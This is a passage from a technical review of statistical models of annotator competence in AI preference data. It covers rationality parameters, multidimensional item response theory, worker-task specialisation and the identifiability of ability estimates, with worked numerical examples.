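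The first measure was reward accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gave the preferred response the higher score. The dual method had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared over 20 random splits of the data. It also did well on most of the outside benchmarks. With batches of 50 questions, it scored 90.6% on an easy set of chat comparisons and 58.0% on Python code, compared with 79.0% and 53.4% for random selection.

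A best-of-N test measured whether better accuracy leads to better choices. Each PRISM question has two to four candidate responses. The reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the researchers looked up the participant's score for that response.

| What the algorithm chose | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and teachers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
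| Teachers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

The dual method's lead over random selection was statistically significant but small, at 1.0 point with batches of 50 and 0.5 with batches of 100. Choosing only the comparisons had brought most of the benefit in the simulation, but here it was slightly worse than random selection. Choosing only the teachers helped with the smaller batches but not the larger ones.

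The full method's advantage suggests that the β values carry some useful information. It is much weaker evidence that they measure competence, because success was measured against the participants' own scores. PRISM's designers sought out controversial subjects where they expected disagreement, so a group's low β could easily reflect a different opinion.

Each β value also applies to a whole group. If half of a group's members are excellent judges of a topic and the other half guess, the group gets a middling β that fits neither half, so a project manager could not use it to decide which member should review medical answers.

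PRISM has only one participant per conversation, as Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?*, so the algorithm could not have chosen a different group as the teacher and recorded its members' answers to the same comparison. Liu and colleagues don't explain whether it chose only among the recorded answers or whether the model generated the missing ones. If the model generated them, the experiment would partly assume the differences between groups that it appears to exploit.

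Most importantly, they never compare how well Model II and Model III fit the data. The rival methods differ in how they choose questions and teachers, so beating them doesn't show that a teacher needs a value for each topic. A direct test would fit both models to the same training data and check which one better predicts held-out choices. On PRISM, Model II would need only 14 values, and if it predicted new choices equally well, the extra values in Model III would be fitting noise.

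Liu and colleagues estimated a profile for each individual teacher in two further experiments, but the teachers were three language models. They sorted the questions of the Anthropic and UltraFeedback preference datasets into five clusters and estimated each model's β in each cluster. The dual method again performed best. Each model's five values had to add up to 10, so all three models had the same average reliability. The estimates could therefore show where a model was stronger or weaker than its own average, but not whether one model was a better judge overall.

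### Rationality that depends on the chosen response

Topic labels don't capture differences between comparisons on the same topic. A statistician might judge most probability questions well but still misjudge a few famously misleading ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets β separately for each answer.

Their main example is the Linda problem. People read a description of a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option, which can't be more probable than the first because it includes it. A method that gave low weight to all tricky questions would also throw away the answers of people who avoided the trap. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that the chosen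 response reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, the rationality parameter is:

β = σ(k(t − D))

The threshold t is the probability at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. With t at 0.5 and k at 10, an answer with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05.

In the earlier example of the physician outvoted by three laypeople, equal weights put the wrong answer 1.1 points ahead. If the judge assigns a 20% probability of bias to the physician's choice and 80% to each layperson's, the correct answer leads by about 2.6 points.

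The main test used a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained on these choices with the adjusted β answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 1, training on the same choices reduced its accuracy to 1.8%.

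This large effect depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, training with the adjusted β beat the fixed version by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge tended to be wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. Together, the judge and these examples provide much of the information that an answer key would.

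Model III estimates a lasting trait of a teacher, which a project could use to assign future work. Response-dependent rationality instead attaches β to the answer, so any two people who choose the same response get the same value. An analyst could average these values for each annotator and topic, but the resulting profile would show how often the annotator's answers matched what a language model rates as sound reasoning.

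### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

Preference data in which specialists and non-specialists judge the same comparisons could show whether abilities differ by domain. MultiPref is the closest to such a dataset. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant domain judged each of its 10,461 comparisons, with 227 annotators in total.

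Jha used it to compare the two pools. The main analysis covers the 2,885 comparisons on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too, which avoids having to resolve disagreements within a pool. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting cases where only one pool called a tie, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

Chance could produce similar figures even if experts and laypeople didn't differ. Suppose all four annotators came from the same pool, and each independently had an 80% chance of choosing the better response. If we split them into two pairs and kept only the comparisons where both members of each pair agreed, the pairs would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time. To isolate the effect of expertise, an analyst would have to compare the expert and lay pairs with pairs drawn at random from the same four people, and Jha doesn't report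 such a comparison.

The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons, despite having degrees in the subject. This may be partly because annotators in MultiPref give an overall preference, and many of their disagreements concern length or formatting. Jha found that the pools diverged about equally often whether the two AI models being compared were close in overall quality or far apart. If the pools diverged mainly because annotators lacked skill at spotting the better response, we might expect them to diverge less as the gap widened, although a model's average quality is only a rough guide to any single response.

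Three language models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Horter and colleagues use an automatic judge to decide which answers to trust. A developer who used such a judge to decide which annotators to trust might therefore favour crowdworkers over experts.

Jha doesn't split the results by domain, so we can't tell whether experts and crowdworkers differ more on medicine than on creative writing. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also combines all subjects, giving each MultiPref annotator a single reliability score. The average is 0.646, and the very low scores belong mostly to people who labelled few comparisons. Separate scores for each domain would be based on even fewer answers, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found only 80 evaluators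 with the minimum of 60 annotations it required to analyze individuals.

Even a single expertise score per annotator can be hard to estimate when questions have only two answer options. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns each annotator's expertise while training a language model, without gold labels. For simulated annotators with a true expertise of 0.9, its estimates were between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with more than two answer options. On a two-option dataset, the estimate was 0.28, though the method still ranked the annotators correctly.

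For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited annotators with science degrees for STEM questions, people with software engineering experience for code, and fluent speakers for prompts in other languages. They report agreement by domain, with a weighted kappa of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual set.

This isn't evidence that specialists agree equally well in every field, because Wang and colleagues filtered the annotations before calculating kappa. They kept only the three that agreed best for each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. Such filtering can raise kappa greatly. For the earlier HelpSteer2 data, they report 0.878 after filtering, whereas Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 without it. Each subset also had its own pool of annotators, so the dataset can't show how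 generalists would have judged the specialists' questions.

Smaller studies show that agreement among experts depends heavily on what they judge:

| Study | What experts judged | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| *What Users Cannot See* (2026) | Whether emotional-support replies soothe, reframe or endorse | Kappa of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) | How to categorise texts | 93%, falling to 60% on texts that divided language models |
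| *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) | Which of two AI-written research reports is better | 58% |

The last figure is close to the 50% expected by chance, though it rests on only ten pairs of reports. The emotional-support ratings are the most instructive for domain abilities, because the same two experts rated the same 60 replies yet agreed well on one quality and poorly on another. A single ability for "emotional support" would hide that difference, so dividing competence by subject may be a mistake.

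*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) measured people's accuracy on a task with right answers, which was to decide whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for local students. The study suggests that the recruitment platform's category for English-language expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Assigning abilities in advance based on this label would not have helped a project identify the more accurate crowdworkers.

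MultiPref's stricter definition of an expert may well work better. But if experts judge only comparisons in their own field, the data can show how they differ from crowdworkers there, not whether they do worse elsewhere. Someone who outperforms crowdworkers on medical questions might be a careful reader who would outperform them on everything. To tell a specialist from a good all-round judge, a project would need the same people to judge comparisons inside and outside their field, including some where the better response is already known.

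## Ability dimensions inferred from the answers

Domains chosen in advance may not match how competence actually divides, and some comparisons, such as one between two programs that calculate drug doses, belong to more than one domain. Fuller versions of multidimensional IRT can help with both problems because they let each item depend on several abilities in its own proportions, which an analyst can estimate from the answers instead of fixing beforehand.

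### When one ability can make up for another

Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis*, present the usual multidimensional model as an extension of the two-parameter model. With two abilities and a guessing floor, it becomes:

P = c_i + (1 − c_i) σ(a_i1 θ_j1 + a_i2 θ_j2 + d_i)

Here θ_j1 and θ_j2 are annotator j's abilities, for example in medicine and code. The loadings a_i1 and a_i2 weight those abilities in item i, and d_i is higher for easier items. Psychometricians call this model compensatory because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

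Suppose an annotator has an ability of −0.5 in medicine and 2 in code. The guessing floor is 0.5, and d_i is 0 for all three items below.

| Item | Loadings (medicine, code) | Weighted sum | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1.5, 0.2 | −0.35 | 71% |
| Code fix | 0.2, 1.5 | 2.9 | 97% |
| Dose calculator | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 91% |

The 71% chance on the medical item is modest, since guessing alone would give 50%. About five points of it come from skill at code, because an annotator with the same medical ability and a code ability of 0 would have a 66% chance.

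The 91% on the dose calculator is harder to believe. If the worse program contains a wrong dose in otherwise flawless code, an annotator needs enough skill at code to find the number and enough medical knowledge to see that it is wrong. The noncompensatory model describes such items by multiplying the chances of passing each step:

P = c_i + (1 − c_i) σ(a_i1(θ_j1 − b_i1)) σ(a_i2(θ_j2 − b_i2))

With discriminations of 1 and difficulties of 0, the annotator has a 38% chance of passing the medical step and an 88% chance of passing the code step. The chance of passing both is 33%, and the guessing floor raises the chance of a correct answer to 67%. A perfect programmer with the same medical ability would reach only 69%, whereas the compensatory model would predict 100%.

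Neither model suits every comparison. If the worse program has both a wrong dose and an obvious bug, either kind of knowledge is enough to reject it, so the compensatory model is more accurate. That model is also easier to fit, and the multidimensional studies below use it.

Chen and Zhang distinguish two ways of using such a model. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which abilities each item draws on and sets the other loadings to zero. Model III of Liu and colleagues, with its fixed list of topics, is close to this. In an exploratory analysis, the analyst estimates all the loadings and then interprets each dimension from the items that load highly on it. The answers alone don't determine the directions of the dimensions (a problem called rotation), so the analyst usually looks for directions in which most loadings are close to zero.

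### Annotators who disagree about what a duck is

Welinder, Branson and colleagues brought this idea into crowdsourcing in 2010 with *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*. They wanted to label images correctly when annotators were good at different parts of the same task. For example, someone looking for ducks may know how to tell them from geese but not from grebes, diving birds that look rather like ducks.

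In their model, each image is a point x_i whose coordinates stand for visual attributes. Each annotator sees a blurred version of the point, weights its coordinates, and answers "yes" if the total is above a personal threshold. This gives:

P(annotator j says "duck") = Φ(w_j1 x_i1 + w_j2 x_i2 − τ_j)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The relative size of the weights w_j1 and w_j2 shows which attributes the annotator relies on, and their overall size shows how clearly the annotator sees those attributes. The threshold τ_j captures the annotator's bias and is high for a cautious annotator.

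Suppose the first coordinate separates ducks from geese and the second separates ducks from grebes. A duck is at (1, 1), a goose at (−1, 1) and a grebe at (1, −1). An annotator with weights of 2 and 2 and a threshold of 2 says "duck" 98% of the time for the duck and 2% of the time for each of the others. An annotator with weights of 2 and 0 and a threshold of 0 does equally well on the duck and the goose, but calls the grebe a duck 98% of the time. A single ability score would rate the second annotator as mediocre without showing that nearly all of the mistakes are on grebes.

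Welinder and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two steps. They update the estimates for the annotators while holding those for the images fixed, then update the images while holding the annotators fixed. They assume that images with and without the target form two separate clusters of points. They also assume that annotators' weights are more likely to be positive than negative, though the model allows for annotators whose answers are reversed.

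The researchers first tested whether the model could find groups of annotators that they had created. Annotators sorted 200 pictures of "greebles", which are invented creatures, into two classes that differed in both height and colour. The researchers told some annotators to go by height and others to go by colour. From the labels alone, the model recovered two dimensions that roughly matched colour and height, and two groups of annotators that matched the instructions. A few people in the colour group had misread an ambiguous instruction and swapped the classes, and the model gave them negative weights to account for this.

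The second test used real birds. Forty online workers looked at each of 240 photographs and said whether they could see a duck. The photographs comprised 50 each of mallards, American black ducks, Canada geese and red-necked grebes, and 40 with no clearly visible bird. The fitted model suggested at least three groups of annotators:

- People who separated ducks from everything else.
- People who counted grebes as ducks.
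- People who counted both grebes and geese as ducks.

The model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD, which has no term for bias. Answering "no" every time would have scored 58.3%. The gain of 17 photographs over majority vote is useful, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the extra dimension and how much from the bias term. The model also had 40 labels per photograph, far more than preference projects usually collect for each item.

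### Sorting workers and tasks into hidden types

*A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2021) replaces continuous abilities with types. Every worker and every task belongs to one of d types, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. A worker's accuracy on a task depends only on the worker's type and the task's type, so workers of one type can be excellent at one type of task and guess at the rest.

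A simpler earlier version, *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Block Model* (2020), contrasts more reliable answers on tasks of the matching type with less reliable answers on the others. If those accuracies were 90% and 60%, log-odds weights would make one specialist count for as much as five other workers. The problem is to find the specialists without knowing the types, the accuracies or the correct labels. The later paper's algorithm works as follows:

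1. All the workers answer the same randomly chosen set of tasks. The algorithm sorts them into d clusters by how often they agree.
2. For each remaining task, it collects answers from several workers in each cluster.
3. It assigns the task to the cluster whose answers are most one-sided, because people who know the answer should agree with each other.
4. It takes a weighted vote. Answers from the matching cluster get a weight of 1, and all other answers get a weight of 1/√(d − 1).

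The first step depends on a small difference in how often workers agree. Suppose there are four equally common types of task, and each worker is right 90% of the time on one type and guesses on the others. Two medical specialists agree on 82% of the medical tasks and 50% of the rest, or 58% overall. A medical specialist and a programmer agree on 50% overall. Workers must answer many of the same tasks before this eight-point gap can be distinguished from chance. Kim and colleagues derive bounds on how many answers the whole procedure needs.

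For example, suppose five workers from each of four clusters judge a medical comparison. The medical cluster votes 5 to 0 for response 1, and the others vote 4 to 1, 3 to 2 and 4 to 1 for response 2. Response 2 wins a plain majority by 11 votes to 9. With four types, each vote from a non-medical cluster has a weight of 0.58 instead of 1, so response 1 wins the weighted vote by about 7.3 to 6.4.

This depends on the model's assumption that nobody does worse than guessing. Suppose instead that the medical cluster votes 4 to 1 for the correct response, while all five programmers choose a plausible but wrong one. The programmers' answers are the most one-sided, so the algorithm treats the comparison as a code task and gives full weight to their wrong answers.

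### Athletes' ages and film release dates

Kim and colleagues collected two datasets on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. In the first, 50 workers judged whether athletes in photographs were over 30. In the second, workers in another 50 jobs looked at a scene from each of a set of Netflix films and series and judged whether it had come out after 2018. Both datasets had 500 images in four equal categories, and each job covered 400 of them, 100 from each category.

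They then used the true answers to classify each worker by the category that person judged best. In the athlete data, workers were wrong 5% to 11% of the time on their own sport and 48% of the time, on average, on the others. The film data showed some overlap between specialisms:

| Error rate on | Action workers | Romance workers | Thriller workers | Science-fiction workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
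| Action | 6% | 20% | 18% | 49% |
| Romance | 52% | 5% | 53% | 49% |
| Thrillers | 55% | 46% | 5% | 21% |
| Science fiction | 19% | 52% | 52% | 6% |

The specialisms are much too strong to be an artefact of classifying people by their best category. That classification guarantees that people will look better in one category, even if they are all guessing. But for someone who guesses, the best of four scores on 100 images each would average about 55% correct, far below the 89% to 95% in these data. No model with one ability per worker could reproduce these specialisms.

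The inferred ability dimensions separate surprisingly clearly by sport. We might expect people to do a little better than chance outside their favourite sport, since someone who has never heard of a basketball player can still estimate his age from a photograph. Preference annotators will probably differ less sharply, because a careful reader can spot some errors in almost any field.

The clustering didn't use the true answers. Kim and colleagues compared the resulting labels with those from majority vote and several methods that give each worker a single reliability score, using random samples of 40% to 80% of the workers' answers. Their algorithm made the fewest errors of the methods that had to infer the task types.

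A second version of the algorithm, which also takes the category of each image as input, did much better still. For each category, it keeps only the clusters whose answers are one-sided on average. On the athlete data, with at least 60% of the answers, it kept only the matching cluster for every sport in all 30 runs. On the film data, it sometimes discarded useful workers' votes. With 80% of the answers, it kept the science-fiction workers' votes on thrillers in only a fifth of the runs, although those votes were right 79% of the time.

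The second version seems better suited to preference data, because the people running a project can usually tell a medical prompt from a coding prompt by reading it. They could label the topics themselves and use the answers only to find out who is good at each. The topic labels needn't be perfect. In simulations with 60 workers and four task types, the second version still made fewer errors than the first when 10% of the tasks were labeled with the wrong type.

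### Texts as test takers and annotators as items

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, infer the number of dimensions as well, and they reverse the usual roles. (MIRT stands for multidimensional IRT.) Ten annotators each labelled the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The comments are the test takers, and the annotators are the test questions:

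P(annotator j labels comment i racist) = Φ(λ_j · θ_i − γ_j)

The vector θ_i gives comment i's position on one or more severity scales. Annotator j's discrimination, λ_j, measures how closely their labels follow those scales. Their threshold, γ_j, is high if they rarely call anything racist.

The ten annotators disagreed widely. One labelled 379 comments as racist and another labelled 1,575. All ten labelled the same 23.8% of comments as not racist and the same 5.2% as racist, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389.

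The model uses a Dirichlet process to divide annotators into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. Each annotator can belong to only one group, and each group has its own severity scale. It sorted the annotators into two groups, of six and four. Their scales had a correlation of 0.60, so the groups ranked most comments in a broadly similar way. The comments they ranked differently tended to contain political vocabulary and opinions about the news.

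The reversal has two main consequences. The first is that no annotator has an ability, and no answer is right or wrong. Annotators 1 and 7, for example, belong to the same group and have the same discrimination, 1.47, but their thresholds are 2.03 and 0.03. For a comment one unit above average in severity, Annotator 1 says "racist" 29% of the time and Annotator 7 does so 92% of the time. An analyst who treated them as test takers would have to decide which of them was making mistakes. Here they are equally informative about severity but differ in how severe a comment must be before they are likely to call it racist.

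The second consequence concerns sample size. In many IRT models, the analyst treats the test takers as a random sample from a population and estimates separate parameters for each item. Ten annotators are a very small sample, while 3,000 comments are a large one. When the comments are the test takers and the annotators are the items, each annotator's parameters are estimated from 3,000 labels, but each comment's position on a group's scale is estimated mainly from the four or six labels from that group.

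The formula's multiplication is the same whichever side the analyst calls the test taker. Welinder and colleagues had also given the coordinates to the images and the weights to the annotators. An annotator's number measures competence only if the model predicts whether the answer is correct, rather than which label the annotator chooses.

Preference data is also harder to model this way because "response 1" is an arbitrary label, whereas "racist" means the same thing for every comment. Applied to comparisons, θ_i would describe how strongly the comparison favours response 1, and its sign would change if someone swapped the responses. The threshold would measure an annotator's habit of choosing the first or the second response. Without that habit, and with only one dimension, the model is essentially σ(β_j(r1 − r2)), where the discrimination β_j takes the place of the rationality parameter.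 With several dimensions, each annotator puts different weights on separate reward differences for qualities such as accuracy and warmth. A low weight on accuracy could mean that an annotator can't detect errors or doesn't mind them.

### How many dimensions?

The standard approach in an exploratory analysis is to fit models with one, two, three or more dimensions and compare them. Adding dimensions never worsens the fit to the existing data, so Chen and Zhang suggest using an information criterion, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters.

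With sparse preference data, choosing the number of dimensions by a criterion that penalises added parameters can hide abilities that exist. The Akaike criterion, a common choice, favours a larger model only if the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data) rises by at least one point per added parameter. A second dimension adds one loading per comparison, so with 5,000 comparisons the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 5,000. If two annotators judge each comparison, there are 10,000 choices, and replacing coin-flip predictions with perfect ones would raise the log-likelihood by only about 6,900. The criterion would almost certainly favour one dimension even if the annotators were specialists, so finding a single dimension in such data is weak evidence that competence is general.

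Other methods also need decisions from the analyst. Kim and colleagues must supply the number of types. They also set a tuning parameter that controls how similar two workers must be to share a cluster. They acknowledge that the data generally can't determine a unique value for it. Raising it produces finer clusters, so a group of medical specialists might split into pharmacists and surgeons. Both the single group and the split could be accurate, and the right choice depends on whether the project needs to assign drug questions and surgical questions to different people.

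A Dirichlet process removes the need to choose the number of groups directly, but the result still depends on assumptions. A prior distribution controls how readily new groups form, and because each annotator belongs to only one group, the model can't represent people whose views fit more than one. Cucco and colleagues found that letting the severity scales correlate improved the model's predictions, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the label an annotator actually gave from about 63% to 68%. But they don't report a comparison with a single-scale model, which would be the most direct evidence that the second scale is needed.

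### Dimensions that are not expertise

A real second dimension may have nothing to do with knowledge. A dimension appears whenever the same people tend to disagree with the others on the same items, whatever the cause. In the greeble experiment, the groups answered differently because the researchers had told them different things. In the duck experiment, some annotators may have been unable to tell a grebe from a duck, while others may have used "duck" loosely for any waterbird. In the immigration data, the groups seem to differ over where political opinion becomes racism. These annotators had similar social backgrounds, so recruiting similar people can't rule out such differences.

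Style is an obvious candidate for an inferred dimension in preference data. Annotators often disagree about length, so an exploratory model might find a dimension for length before one for medicine. If the better medical answers happened to be short, annotators who like long answers would also look weak at medicine. Naming the dimensions in advance doesn't remove this problem, because a dimension labeled "medicine" could still measure a taste for length.

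Differences in effort can also produce ability dimensions. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) lists fatigue and malicious behaviour alongside missing expertise as influences on annotators' performance. If every session ends with medical comparisons, the annotators who tire most quickly will make most of their mistakes on those, and the model will estimate their medical ability as low. Putting the comparisons in random order would prevent this. An annotator who looked up answers about football players but not baseball players would be a harder case, because their accuracy on football would be real but would depend on their continuing to look up the answers.

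Cucco and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes every label is a genuine judgement. They propose adding a floor for people who label comments "racist" at random and a ceiling for people who miss obvious racism because they are tired or have lost interest. These terms would account for carelessness that affects all comments equally, but not for carelessness that gets worse during a session or on long texts.

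The simplest way to test what a dimension means is to check whether its loadings correlate with a measurable feature, such as the difference in length between the two responses. A stronger test is to check whether annotators who score high on a medical dimension are more accurate on medical gold comparisons not used to fit the model, both when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter. Analysts could also edit responses to equal length and collect new judgements. If the same annotators still disagree with the others on the same medical questions, length is not the explanation, although a difference in values still might be.

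## What the data can and cannot identify

Gold comparisons and edited responses can help an analyst work out what an ability dimension means, but other doubts remain however many choices a project collects. Two different sets of abilities and difficulties sometimes give every possible pattern of choices the same probability, so the choices cannot show which set is correct. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable.

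When several descriptions of the annotators fit the data equally well, an analyst can choose one by adding a constraint, such as fixing the average ability at zero. The constraint is a harmless convention if it only separates equivalent descriptions, like measuring altitude from sea level. If it also rules out descriptions that aren't equivalent, it is a claim about the annotators and may be false.

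### Reversing every ability and every label

Without an answer key, the two-parameter model gives annotator j a probability of σ(z_i a_i(θ_j − b_i)) of choosing response 1, where the unknown sign z_i shows which response is better. Reversing the signs of all the labels, abilities and difficulties gives:

(−z_i) a_i (−θ_j − (−b_i)) = z_i a_i (θ_j − b_i)

Every probability stays the same, but the best annotators have become the worst and every comparison has the opposite answer.

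Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, work out exactly how much is ambiguous in a closely related model. Their judges are language models that compare the answers of other language models. Judge k prefers model 1 to model 2 with probability σ(γ_k(s_1 − s_2)), where s is a model's quality and γ_k plays the part of the rationality parameter β. They prove that two sets of values fit equally well only if they are related like this, for some number a other than zero and some number b:

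new s = a × old s + b

new γ = old γ / a

A negative a produces the label flip, a positive a stretches or shrinks the scale, and b moves its zero point. These are the only ambiguities if every judge can be asked about every pair of models and the models aren't all equally good. Xu and colleagues therefore need only require that the scores add up to zero, that the logarithms of the γ values add up to zero, and that every γ is positive.

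Requiring a positive γ for one trusted judge would have been enough to remove the flip, and requiring it for all judges also assumes that none of them is reliably wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that language models rarely behave adversarially, but the assumption is riskier for human annotators like Stella.

In the paper's simulations, the squared errors under the conventions above shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. The standard Bradley–Terry model in effect sets every γ to 1, which was false in these simulations. As the data grew, its 95% confidence intervals narrowed around biased estimates, so they contained the true scores less and less often.

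The flip is a bigger problem when annotators have a separate ability for each domain. If no comparison draws on more than one domain, reversing all the medical abilities and labels while leaving the code ones alone doesn't change the fit. With five domains, 2⁵ = 32 solutions fit equally well. Gold comparisons about code settle the direction only for code, so a project needs some in every domain.

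A few gold comparisons are enough to choose between the two solutions, because they make opposite predictions. If an annotator is right about a typical medical comparison 90% of the time under one solution and 10% under the other, three correct answers to gold comparisons favour the first by 729 to 1. Correcting a myth that affects only some medical comparisons takes far more gold comparisons, as in the earlier example of the eight believers.

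A guessing floor of 0.5 also removes the flip, but only by assuming that nobody does worse than chance.

### Rotating the abilities

Suppose a medical item has loadings of (1, 0) on two abilities and a code item has loadings of (0, 1). Turning all the loadings and abilities by 45 degrees changes the numbers but not the predictions. If Q is the matrix that performs the turn, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so:

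(Qa_i)ᵀ(Qθ_j) = a_iᵀQᵀQθ_j = a_iᵀθ_j

| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Medical item's loadings | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code item's loadings | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Nurse's abilities | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Programmer's abilities | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

The nurse's log-odds on the medical item are 2 before the turn. Afterwards they are 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41, which is also 2.

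The two columns describe competence differently. Before the turn, there are two separate skills and each person has one. After the turn, the second number is a general competence that both people have equally, and the first is a leaning towards medicine or code. We can't tell from the choices which description is right. A manager who read the first number after the turn as medical skill would conclude that the programmer prefers wrong medical answers, when the programmer is only guessing.

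The usual conventions don't determine how the ability axes are rotated. As Chen and colleagues explain in their IRT review, analysts normally give each ability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but uncorrelated abilities that meet these conditions still meet them after a rotation.

This problem matters for learning which annotators are good at medicine, but not for just predicting their choices. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, prove that the estimated probabilities of each response approach the true ones, on average, as the numbers of people and items grow, even if many responses are missing. The estimated loadings approach the true ones only up to a rotation.

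The usual remedy is to look for a rotation that brings most loadings close to zero. This worked well on a 79-item personality questionnaire. Three dimensions predicted the answers best, and after rotation they corresponded to extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism, the three traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. Preference comparisons are harder because nobody writes them to measure one skill each.

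### Fixing the axes with a Q-matrix

A Q-matrix is a table, specified in advance, of which items draw on which abilities. The analyst estimates the loading where the entry is 1 and fixes it at zero where the entry is 0.

| Item | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1 | 0 |
| Code fix | 0 | 1 |
| Dose calculator | 1 | 1 |

The 45-degree turn is now impossible because it would give the medical item a nonzero loading on the second ability, where the table has a 0.

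Not every Q-matrix works. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, give the exact condition for large datasets. To identify an ability, an analyst needs, for each of the other abilities, a substantial share of items that draw on the first ability but not on that other one. Suppose half of the comparisons are code fixes, half are dose calculators, and none are purely medical. Every comparison that needs medicine also needs code, so the condition fails for medicine. The reason is that for any number c:

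a_m θ_m + a_c θ_c = a_m(θ_m + cθ_c) + (a_c − c a_m)θ_c

The letter m stands for medicine, and the subscript c stands for code. The "medical ability" in the brackets on the right can include any amount of coding skill without changing the fit. More comparisons of dose calculators would never solve this, but purely medical comparisons would.

The safest design gives each ability many items that draw on it alone, but other designs can work too. Suppose a project covers medicine, code and law, and all its comparisons are about dose calculators (medicine and code), malpractice (medicine and law) or software licences (code and law). Every item draws on two abilities, yet the design identifies all three abilities up to sign and scale. Medicine, for instance, is the only ability that dose calculators and malpractice share. The annotators' mix of abilities also has to vary enough. If their skill at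 medicine always matched their skill at code, no design could separate the two.

*Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (Cui and Xu, 2026) derives the smallest number of zeros that is enough. With K abilities, it is K(K − 1)/2 if the analyst assumes the abilities are uncorrelated and K(K − 1) if they may be correlated. For five abilities, that is 10 and 20 zeros. The larger number applies to annotators, since careful people probably do better in every domain. Cui and Xu quote the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who thought requiring mental traits to be uncorrelated was as unnecessary as requiring height and weight to be uncorrelated.

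The zeros must also be in the right places. When abilities may be correlated, each needs at least K − 1 items that don't draw on it, and those items must draw on the other abilities in sufficiently different proportions. Even when abilities are uncorrelated, the minimum number of zeros may not be enough. For example, if one item needs code and law but no medicine, and another needs only medicine, there are three zeros, the minimum for three abilities. But code and law have their only zeros on the same item, so an analyst can still rotate them into each other.

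One "pure" item for each ability, drawing on that ability alone, meets the condition. This result concerns which values could be told apart if we knew every response probability exactly. In practice, the directions of the axes are only as certain as the loadings of those few items. If three annotators judged each pure comparison, the axes would be very uncertain, so a project should use many. Cui and Xu also show that the margins of error depend on which constraints the analyst chose, so a margin calculated under one set can be wrong under another.

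Topic labels are a simple Q-matrix with a single 1 in each row, so Model III, which Liu and colleagues use, has no rotation problem. Each zero is still an assumption that the comparison does not depend on that ability. If someone labels all the dose calculators "code", the model will count medical knowledge as coding skill.

### At least three items for each ability

Even with a correct Q-matrix, some parameters can be poorly determined. *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (Suzuki, 2026) studies this using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. The matrix is singular if some change in the parameters has, to a first approximation, no effect on the probabilities. Analysts normally invert the matrix to get standard errors, but a singular matrix has no inverse.

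Rotation can make the matrix singular, and so can including an ability that no item actually draws on. Suzuki proves that there can be other causes and gives a formula for counting them. In the simplest case, abilities are independent and each item draws on at most one of them. The matrix then loses one more rank for every ability that has only one or two items. Having at least three items per ability is necessary and sufficient to avoid this loss.

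Each item has two unknowns, its discrimination and its difficulty. If everyone answers all the items that draw on an ability, the data provide one fewer independent probability than there are possible patterns of right and wrong answers, because the probabilities of the patterns add up to 1.

| Items drawing on the ability | Unknowns | Probabilities from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
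| 3 | 6 | 7 |

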